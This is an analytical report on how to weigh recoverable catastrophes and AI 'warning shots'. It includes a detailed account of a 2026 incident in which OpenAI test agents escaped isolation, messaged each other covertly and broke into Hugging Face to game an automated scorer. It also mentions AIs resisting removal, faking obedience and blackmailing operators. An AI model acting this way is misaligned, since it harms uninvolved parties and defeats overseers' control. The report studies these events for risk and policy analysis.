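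A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. Of those, eight were bounded and four were strict. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

Stix and colleagues define persistence as how hard it is to interrupt a harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall. This doesn't measure how hard it is to recover afterwards. A nuclear war that an AI provoked, for example, might end within a week and still leave the survivors unable to rebuild. Their graph also uses one damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so it can't show a harm that is mild but permanent. They left out disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their eight bounded scenarios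 therefore provide little evidence about how often civilisation would recover.

### A family of endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as different forms of existential catastrophe. They describe the state of the world by whether humans survive, how much civilisational capacity remains, and how much influence people have over their future. These three can't be measured on a single scale, and keeping one doesn't make up for permanently losing another.

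Humanity therefore has to avoid all three endpoints. Suppose that after some catastrophe it has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one. Its chance of avoiding all three is 73 per cent if the endpoints are independent, 90 per cent if they always occur together, and 70 per cent if no two of them ever occur together.

Separate measures are useful for describing what a disaster has destroyed, but anyone who ranks research still has to compare a loss of influence with a loss of life.

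### The three parts of severity

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the value of the future is the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. A disaster's cost is the area between the old curve and the new one. Deaths and lost decades make a dip in the curve, while a failed recovery lowers everything after it. A civilisation that recovers may also face a higher risk that the curve ends early. The severity weight is roughly the sum of these three losses:

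$$s=h+f\ell+(1-f)\frac{R_1-R_0}{1-R_0}$$

Here *h* is the direct harm as a share of the reference future's value, *f* is the chance that recovery fails, and *ℓ* is the weight of a failed recovery. *R*₀ is the risk of a later existential catastrophe in the reference future, and *R*₁ is the same risk in a world that has recovered from the disaster. The last term treats a later existential catastrophe as a total loss. It divides by 1 − *R*₀ because the value of the reference future already accounts for *R*₀.

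Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic kills 800 million people, and the reference future contains Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives. Civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of failing to recover, which would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value. If it does recover, its later existential risk is 12 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

| Part | Calculation | Contribution to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 800 million ÷ 10^16 | 0.00000008 |
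| Failed recovery | 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Higher later risk | 0.99 × 0.02 ÷ 0.9 | 0.022 |
| Total | | 0.031 |

The direct harm is about a 400,000th of the total. For someone who counts only people alive today, the direct harm alone has a weight of 0.1, and the other two parts matter only if they affect those people.

In the first section's example, the pandemic needed a weight of 0.18 to match the expected loss from AI takeover. It would reach that if recovery had a 10 per cent chance of failing and later risk rose from 10 to 19 per cent. (Any of that extra risk that is itself a risk of AI takeover should count only once.)

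### Evidence that survivors would rebuild

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

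Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Leftover food and supplies would give people time to learn how to farm and fish. Some might fail, as members of the Franklin expedition did when they starved in the Arctic without the local Inuit's hunting skills. But probably more than a billion people are already subsistence farmers.

Survivors would also live in scattered groups. Suppose there are 800 groups of 10,000 people, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all die out is about 1 in 3,000, assuming one group's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If a single drought or disease could reach many groups, extinction would be more likely.

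The population could recover quickly after a catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of earlier interviews, Rodriguez says that a population that lost 90 per cent of its members could regain its former size within a century at the growth rate of the 1960s. At the slower rate she assumes for farming societies, this would take about 240 years. But her study leaves out later catastrophes, permanent stagnation and lasting dystopias, so it is much stronger evidence that people would survive than that they would regain their prospects.

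Ord says in the same collection that estimates of the chance of recovery range from 10 to 99.9 per cent. He finds the lowest hard to believe, because civilisation has arisen independently more than five times. Industrialisation, however, has started only once, and Beckstead (2015) reports in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* that historians disagree about whether it would happen again. David Christian thinks people were bound to learn to use fossil fuels eventually, whereas Joel Mokyr thinks the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that might never have appeared.

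MacAskill is fairly optimistic that civilisation would recover. In a note that Arepo quotes, he puts the chance at 95 per cent or more with today's natural resources, but at less than 90 per cent if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Using up those fuels would therefore at least double the chance that civilisation fails to recover, and the part of the severity weight that depends on it. Haydn Belfield, commenting on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, says his own research also found unrecoverable collapse unlikely.

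No past catastrophe closely tests these estimates. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed about 5 per cent of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came long before industrial civilisation.

### Depleted resources

Arepo argues that a civilisation could regain modern technology and still have much worse prospects. People have already used the coal, oil and metal ores that were easiest to reach, so a second civilisation might progress more slowly and spend longer able to destroy itself. If *r* is the yearly risk of collapse, *N* is the number of years between the invention of nuclear weapons and the settlement of other stars, and progress is *F* times slower the second time, the second civilisation's chance of success is

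$$(1-r)^{N\times F}$$

Suppose *r* is 0.1 per cent and *N* is 120 years. Present civilisation has already survived 80 of those years, so it has a 96 per cent chance of surviving the rest. A successor that progressed 16 times more slowly would have a 15 per cent chance of surviving the whole period. Collapse would therefore have a weight of about 0.84 even if recovery were certain. If progress were four times slower, the weight would be about 0.35. Even at the original speed it would be about 0.08, because the successor would have to survive the first 80 years again.

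Arepo admits that *F* is hard to estimate even roughly. The formula also keeps the yearly risk constant, though a poorer society might build fewer dangerous weapons, or might be less able to prevent their use. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that survivors could reuse the metal and other materials left in old cities. Arepo replies that much of the metal could corrode within about 500 years, so reusing it would help less if recovery were slow.

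*Irrecoverable collapse* argues that preventing a collapse without recovery may be more important than preventing extinction if such a collapse is more likely and would destroy nearly as many future lives. However, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after disasters, told 80,000 Hours that rebuilding without fossil fuels would be harder but probably still possible. He was optimistic about recovery in general but didn't consider it certain. One of his worries was a disaster that destroyed the grass family, which includes wheat and maize.

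### Worse values and greater risks afterwards

People might rebuild their cities after a catastrophe without rebuilding tolerance or democracy. Beckstead notes that recent social progress is historically unusual and that nobody fully understands what caused it. A disaster that hit open societies hardest could leave authoritarian governments in charge of the recovery. Denkenberger suggests that survivors might also become less trusting. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* argues that disasters can change how societies develop even if humanity survives.

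A disaster is a risk factor if it makes a later existential catastrophe more likely. Beckstead describes several ways this could happen. A long pause in scientific progress might give another disaster time to strike, or a breakdown of peace might restart large biological weapons programmes. The scientists who build superintelligence might be less careful and work for a violent dictatorship, and might be more likely to give it the wrong goals.

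Beckstead guesses that recovery is much more likely than not. But he thinks disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people are much more likely than extinction for almost every danger except possibly AI. If a pandemic on that scale is 50 times as likely as one that kills everyone, the two have the same expected loss even when the smaller one is given only 0.02 times the weight of extinction. Beckstead therefore puts the long-run risks from the two kinds of event in roughly the same range. For AI, he thinks extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe, in which case differences in probability would do little to offset the lesser catastrophe's lower weight.

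People might also learn from disasters in ways that reduce later risk. A disaster could delay dangerous technology by more than it delays moral and political progress, giving people more time to prepare. Beckstead doubts that such a delay would help much. He expects most preparation for advanced AI to become easier as the technology gets closer, and thinks the character of the people and institutions in charge matters more.

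### AI systems still at large

Rebuilding would be harder if the AI systems that caused the disaster were still active. Unlike a virus, an AI system might search for hidden survivors if it expected them to threaten its plans. It could attack many scattered groups at once, so being scattered would protect them much less than Rodriguez's calculation suggests.

Switching off one AI system might not be enough for recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that other copies could keep running elsewhere, and that people or software might already have acted on the system's output. If hospitals and power grids depended on the system, switching it off could also do serious harm. Independent backup services and people who still knew how to work without AI would make recovery much more likely.

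A severe collapse could also stop the AI systems, because they need electricity, repairs and new chips. The danger is greatest if the systems can maintain their own equipment, or if enough industry survives to keep them running but not enough for people to regain control.

### Recoverability as a forecast

Calling a disaster recoverable means predicting what survivors will manage to do, perhaps over several centuries. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

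A small error in this prediction can greatly change a threat's weight. Suppose an analyst calls the 800-million-death pandemic recoverable and counts only its direct harm, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it permanently destroys 90 per cent of the future's value. The pandemic's weight should then be about 0.045, more than 500,000 times the analyst's figure. The opposite mistake has a much smaller effect. If an analyst gives AI takeover a weight of 0.9 but overlooks a 5 per cent chance of complete recovery, the correct weight is 0.855.

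Ord's cut-off can also exclude a large loss, since he counts a collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors are more likely to die out than to rebuild. If they had a 55 per cent chance of rebuilding, the collapse wouldn't count, even though it would destroy 45 per cent of the future's expected value, assuming a rebuilt civilisation had the same prospects as before.

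The chance of recovering from a disaster, if one happens, can fall even when the world becomes safer. Suppose there is a 9 per cent chance of a recoverable disaster and a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable one. If research cuts the chance of a recoverable disaster to 4 per cent, the share of disasters that are recoverable falls from 90 to 80 per cent, although no disaster has become harder to recover from.

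Stored food, backup communications and plans for ending a war quickly also reduce *f*, the chance that recovery fails, even if they don't prevent the disaster. Christian Ruhl, who advises donors on nuclear risk, told 80,000 Hours that only about one in thirty philanthropic dollars spent on nuclear issues over roughly a decade went to limiting the damage after a war begins.

With AI, it may be hard to tell when a disaster has become unrecoverable. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can develop gradually and that bounded loss of control can become strict. If engineers restored every service after an attack but missed a copy of the AI that caused it, they would record a recovery while the larger disaster continued.

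## Whether recoverable disasters deserve weight as warnings

A disaster that civilisation survives may frighten people into preventing a worse one. AI safety researchers call a limited AI failure that has this effect a warning shot. An attack in which terrorists used AI to kill a million people would deserve a lower severity weight than its damage alone suggests if governments responded by making AI takeover much less likely, and a higher one if they responded by racing to build stronger AI.

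The phrase "warning shot" comes from soldiers, who fire a shot meant to miss so that someone stops. Yudkowsky used a different image when he argued that there may be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI. Political scientists have an older term, "focusing events". *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) reports that many researchers think governments won't adopt strict and costly measures without harmful incidents or near misses. The examples of warning shots in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) include a small disaster, an AI that slowly accumulates resources, and an AI that tries to do something misaligned and fails. The break-in by AI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more recent candidate.

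The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In 2023 Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened to kill people or report them to the police. Some people saw this as a warning about misaligned AI, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch, and many found it funny because Sydney couldn't carry out its threats. Gwern thinks most early failures will look like this, because an AI too weak to do real harm also looks incompetent. People who promise to worry once they see a warning shot therefore haven't committed to treating any particular event as one.

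Near misses can even reassure people. Some take the close calls of the Cold War as evidence that nuclear war was never likely, since no city was bombed. Gwern compares this to industrial accidents, which often develop because staff ignore one small fault after another when nothing bad has happened yet.

People can partly avoid the circularity by naming events in advance. Someone who says "I'll support a pause if an AI copies itself out of a company's servers" has made a commitment that others can check. But the objection still matters for severity weights, because a disaster's value as a warning depends on how people react to it, and any credit for that value has to rest on a forecast of their reaction.

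### The conditions for an effective warning

A disaster has to surprise people to serve as a warning. If AI-assisted cyberattacks get slightly worse every year, people may get used to each new level and never decide that things have gone too far.

For a disaster to serve as a warning about AI, people also have to blame AI for it. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators would have to work out where the pathogen came from and show that an AI model had given important help. The company that ran the model might not have kept the conversations, or might not want anyone to look at them.

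A recoverable disaster works as a warning only if people turn against the activity that makes the larger disaster likely, and they may not do that even if they blame AI. They might want more powerful AI to design vaccines after a pandemic or to defend their networks after a cyberattack on the power grid. They might also be too angry at the country behind the cyberattack to think about AI at all.

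The warning also has to come while a realistic response could still prevent the larger catastrophe, and that chance may be lost years before the catastrophe happens. A very severe pandemic could use up the remaining time, because governments would be busy caring for the sick while AI companies kept developing their systems.

If each of these four conditions independently had a 70 per cent chance of being met, a disaster would have only a 24 per cent chance of meeting them all.

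### How preventing accidents could backfire

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They argue that AI safety measures could do the same. They assume that a serious failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen eventually, that a failure does more harm the more powerful the AI is, and that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. Under these assumptions, safety measures make the expected outcome worse.

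One could reply that safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. The philosophers doubt this, because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and the last small improvements in reliability are the hardest. Even if safety and danger grew at the same average rate, danger would sometimes get ahead, and a later lapse would involve more powerful AI. One could also reply that people could limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber.

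The argument also covers only the first failure. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but AI companies might carry on after an accident and have a much worse one later. The early failure then only adds to the harm, unless people learn from it or stop.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a worldwide ban on more powerful AI to be one of four main ways humanity might survive, and accidents to be one of the more plausible routes to a ban. In their example, safety technology prevents an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster occurs, nobody intervenes, and by 2040 companies have built a system that can get around the old safety technology and destroys humanity.

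The argument works even if only people alive today count. Suppose the city has a million people, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a later AI system will kill all eight billion people alive. Suppose also that losing the city would raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and that a ban would halve the later risk. Losing the city would then save four million lives in expectation, four times the number lost in the city.

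But the example assumes that the technology that saved the city would be useless ten years later. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that work on small accidents may teach researchers how to prevent large ones. If the technology also cut the later risk by more than 0.375 per cent, saving the city would be the better choice even on these numbers.

Cappelen and his co-authors expect an accident to produce a ban only if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers can't claim to have fixed it with a small change. They note that an accident that killed half of humanity would probably persuade the survivors but is unlikely to happen, while small accidents are likely but easy to ignore. A near miss might be enough. They also consider whether people who want a ban might fake an accident, which could discredit real warnings if anyone found out.

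Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", working to turn any accident that happens into support for a ban. They don't conclude that every accident should be allowed to happen, since preventing one spares its victims and may barely change the chance of a ban.

### Replies to the accident argument

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will work as warnings. Companies that profit from AI can describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one may come too late. There may be no accident at all, because a misaligned AI could behave well until it was strong enough to win. They suggest using anger about job losses instead, since mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch and trade unions already know how to organise. However, they accept that rapid automation could lead to authoritarian governments, or give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI.

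In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that some dangers build up without causing accidents. Banks spent decades reducing their reserves before the financial crisis, but as long as they could borrow from one another, no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules. Gradual disempowerment and flawed-value lock-in could also develop without an accident.

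Vredenburgh objects on moral grounds to a regulator leaving safety rules weak in the belief that only an accident will produce a ban. Such a regulator intends the victims' deaths to help everyone else, and so uses the victims merely as a means. A regulator who kept the rules weak only to encourage economic growth might escape that charge, but then a useful accident would be a matter of luck.

In a December 2025 reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne said they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them, in the ordinary sense of standing by when one could and should help. They only want people to make better use of the accidents that happen. This answers much of the moral objection, but it fits awkwardly with part of their original paper. That paper said people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable for accidents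 over licensing AI models before release, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

They also doubt the plan to use job losses as a warning. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England, and unrest in one country has little influence on another country's AI policy. Fast automation would make AI harder to remove, because more of the economy would depend on it.

### Early disasters from weaker AI

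In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. Any disaster that leaves people able to respond would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

Suppose a terrorist persuades an AI model to ignore its safety training and help design a plague. AI companies might say that the real danger is bad people using AI, so good people need better AI to defend against pandemics. Or they might say that the model was too stupid to notice the trick, so the next one should be smarter. Either response could speed up work on superintelligence.

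Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that by August 2025, AI models had already faked obedience, cheated on tests and, in laboratory scenarios, tried to blackmail their operators. This caused little reaction, partly because it was rare or happened in artificial tests, although some people in 2010 had expected such behaviour to alarm the world. Each later attempt may seem like old news, even if it is more competent.

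The case is weaker if many different AI systems want power. The first to try may be the most overconfident one, and people would learn about takeover itself from its failure. If 100 systems each independently had a 5 per cent chance of trying too early, the chance that at least one would is over 99 per cent. Copies of the same model probably wouldn't decide independently, though, and people might react to a very foolish attempt as they did to Sydney.

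### Apollo 1 and COVID-19

Yudkowsky and Soares use two historical cases to show how differently people can respond to a disaster. In January 1967, a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaky cooling pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. The redesigned spacecraft worked on 15 of the next 16 missions, and six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon succeeded.

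The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions but led to no comparable reform of risky virus research. Biosecurity experts had already warned about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether a leak caused the pandemic, but they argue that even a small chance of it was enough reason to ban the most dangerous experiments, which few researchers perform. In August 2025 this research was continuing with few restrictions worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The subject had also become more political, which may have made a ban harder to achieve.

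COVID-19 surprised people, and there was time to act, but they couldn't agree on what had caused it, so they never directed their anger at laboratories. After the Apollo 1 fire, nobody doubted that the spacecraft was at fault. NASA also had a strong reason to fix it, because reform allowed the Moon programme to continue, whereas banning gain-of-function research would have ended some scientists' work.

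Apollo 1 is therefore a better precedent for making a technology safer than for giving it up. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies could learn from a disaster even in the way NASA did. When a model misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, because they can't find the underlying fault, as NASA could with the damaged wire.

Cappelen and colleagues give more encouraging examples of people abandoning a technology. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979 injured no one but had a large effect on American nuclear power. They say that nobody has built an entirely new nuclear plant in the United States since. Utilities have, however, added two reactors to an existing plant in Georgia. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and neither has led to a general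 ban. None of the bans or reforms has lasted anywhere near the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues want from a ban on powerful AI.

A few examples chosen to illustrate an argument can't show how often warnings work. They do suggest that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly people will react, since Three Mile Island killed nobody but changed the nuclear industry. But a strong reaction isn't always good. If the accident led power companies to build fewer reactors and burn more coal instead, the reaction may have killed people.

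### Preparing a response

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares say this happened because some officials already wanted to overthrow it and used the attacks as an opportunity. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if a weak AI caused the disaster, but only if people in several governments were ready with the proposal.

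The example counts against the hope that disasters will lead to wise policy. A crisis benefits those who have prepared for it, whether or not their plan addresses its cause, and AI companies can also prepare.

Preparation could include deciding who would investigate an AI accident, what evidence companies would have to keep, and which activities would stop during the investigation. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that institutions need ways to learn from incidents together and respond jointly. Companies have little reason to pay for this on their own, because everyone would share the benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that different decision-makers may find different warnings convincing. For example, a general might react to a military demonstration that a health minister would ignore.

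### The break-even calculation

Let *d* be a disaster's severity weight before counting its effect on later risk. Let *L* be the expected loss from later AI catastrophes, and let *c* be the proportion by which people's reaction cuts that loss. The disaster's full weight is then

$$s=d-cL$$

If the reaction makes later catastrophes more likely, *c* is negative. Suppose the disaster destroys 0.01 of the future's value and the expected loss from later catastrophes is 0.10.

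| Effect of the reaction on later expected loss | Later expected loss | Full weight of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 20% | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Cuts it by 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| No effect | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Raises it by 10% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Raises it by 20% | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The disaster does more good than harm only if it cuts later expected loss by more than 10 per cent. If it raises that loss by 10 per cent, its weight doubles.

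The break-even point depends on how dangerous the future already looks. If the later expected loss is 0.50, people's reaction offsets the disaster by cutting that loss by 2 per cent. If it is 0.02, their reaction would have to cut it by half. Someone very worried about AI takeover therefore has more reason to care how people react, but a bad reaction would also do more damage by that person's estimates.

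For small accidents, the reaction can matter more than the accident. Even if only the eight billion people alive today count, an accident that kills 10,000 has a direct weight of 0.00000125. If the expected loss later is 0.10, changing it by slightly more than 0.001 per cent would outweigh those deaths.

*L* has to include all later outcomes. Suppose 0.06 of the 0.10 comes from AI takeover and 0.04 from flawed-value lock-in. After the disaster, a frightened public might accept a powerful world agency that cuts the loss from takeover by a third but raises the loss from lock-in by half. Each change is 0.02, so they cancel, and the disaster would have no value as a warning even though it made takeover much less likely.

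### Why this doesn't justify permitting disasters

Nobody knows whether the reaction to a given disaster would help. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it cuts later loss by 20 per cent, a 20 per cent chance that it raises later loss by 25 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance that it does nothing. On average, later loss falls by 1 per cent, so the disaster's weight falls only from 0.01 to 0.009, and preventing it is still well worthwhile. If the chances of the good and bad reactions are swapped, the weight rises to 0.0135. No evidence is precise enough to tell these two cases apart.

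Preparation looks much better because it could make the disaster less harmful without making it more likely. If it doubled the chance of the good reaction to 60 per cent and left the chance of the bad one at 20 per cent, the disaster's weight would fall to 0.003.

The victims also have claims that severity weights don't capture. With 10^16 future lives at stake, a million deaths have a weight of one in ten billion. Anyone who relied on that weight alone could justify killing a million people for a tiny and very uncertain reduction in later risk. Most moral views forbid this, including many that give great importance to future generations. The victims would not have agreed to it, and many might have had nothing to do with AI.

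A plan to permit disasters would probably defeat itself too. Sterri and Skjelbred observe that it is hard to campaign convincingly after an accident if you did nothing to prevent it. If the public learned that safety researchers had let people die to make a point, it would have good reason to ignore their next warning.

People may learn the same lesson from harmless demonstrations. Researchers can show under controlled conditions that a model tries to escape or helps with a dangerous task. Regulators do something similar when they stress-test banks, which Vredenburgh mentions as a way to find weaknesses before a crisis. A demonstration that cut the later expected loss of 0.10 by 2 per cent would produce a gain of 0.002. A disaster that itself caused a loss of 0.01 would have to cut the later expected loss by 12 per cent for the same net gain.

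People may dismiss demonstrations as artificial, as many did with the laboratory evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Researchers can make demonstrations harder to dismiss by first asking sceptics what result would change their minds, then running that test.

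## What the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion was harder to dismiss than a laboratory demonstration because the victim was a real company with no part in the test. It also did little damage, so it is a good case for checking whether people fix the underlying problem after a limited failure.

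### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but failed at both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but they had misunderstood it, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

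Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. It described the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

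OpenAI had already missed smaller warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. Security staff repaired it, and the tests resumed because the people leading the response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. This sequence fits Gwern's comparison with industrial accidents, in which staff fail to act on one small fault after another.

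### OpenAI's changes

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or use the internet. It also shut down the research model mainly responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models it planned to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to internal tests like the one that went wrong. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity it watches.

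OpenAI attributed these changes to both the intrusion and Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework, which dates from 2023, already required a slowdown at that level (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

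OpenAI's conclusion about Astra can't explain the first stoppage, which came earlier. The new monitoring of internal tests also closes a gap that the intrusion exposed. But OpenAI might well have slowed its training in August even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

### The employees' letter and the outside investigation

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to the programmer Willison (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

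The intrusion probably helped the letter get attention. In the same week, Altman said that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects both the letter and his remark to the breach. But the signatories said they were concerned about competition between companies whose AI increasingly does the research, and people had worried about that well before July.

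The outside investigation is a clearer result of the intrusion. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers said that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

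They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. Their work mainly covered one week of the agents' behaviour and left out OpenAI's planned remedies, so it can't show whether those remedies work. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to search training data for similar behaviour.

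### Congress and the courts

The first bills appeared too quickly to have been written from scratch in response to the intrusion. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. One of them, Nathaniel Moran, had already introduced an incident-reporting bill on 25 June. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

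More proposals followed in September, but the Senate had no timetable for voting on them, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, with the intrusion as its main example. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Senator Josh Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. The senators disagreed about slowing AI development. Joni Ernst said China wouldn't pause if the United States did, while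 Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

By 4 December, there were three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. That is a real change in what politicians will support, though Astra and other incidents may have contributed. The White House has also given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This may change what companies do sooner than any bill, but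 it is less closely connected to the intrusion, since the FRONTIER Act had proposed outside audits in July.

The lawsuits depend much more directly on the intrusion. Fifteen states demanded explanations from OpenAI on 3 August, and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

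California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, financial penalties and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight states had already sued the company over harm from ChatGPT, but a court order in this case could force OpenAI to keep safeguards that it can currently drop.

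### Disagreement about the cause

Several policy researchers consider the intrusion a clear warning about AI itself. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts more serious incidents because AI systems are becoming more capable while developers still struggle to control them. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) makes a similar argument and recommends more alignment research and a requirement to report incidents that involve unreleased models. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) puts more emphasis on institutions, blaming both the AI companies' cybersecurity and the government's AI oversight system.

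The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI turned an embarrassing failure into an advertisement. By describing its models as capable enough to escape, the company drew attention away from the people who had turned down the safeguards. Politicians then turned to kill switches, which address an overpowerful machine, when they should have required audits, incident reports and secure testing. Klonick doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the attack. Hype couldn't explain the basic facts, because Hugging Face published its account and called in law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

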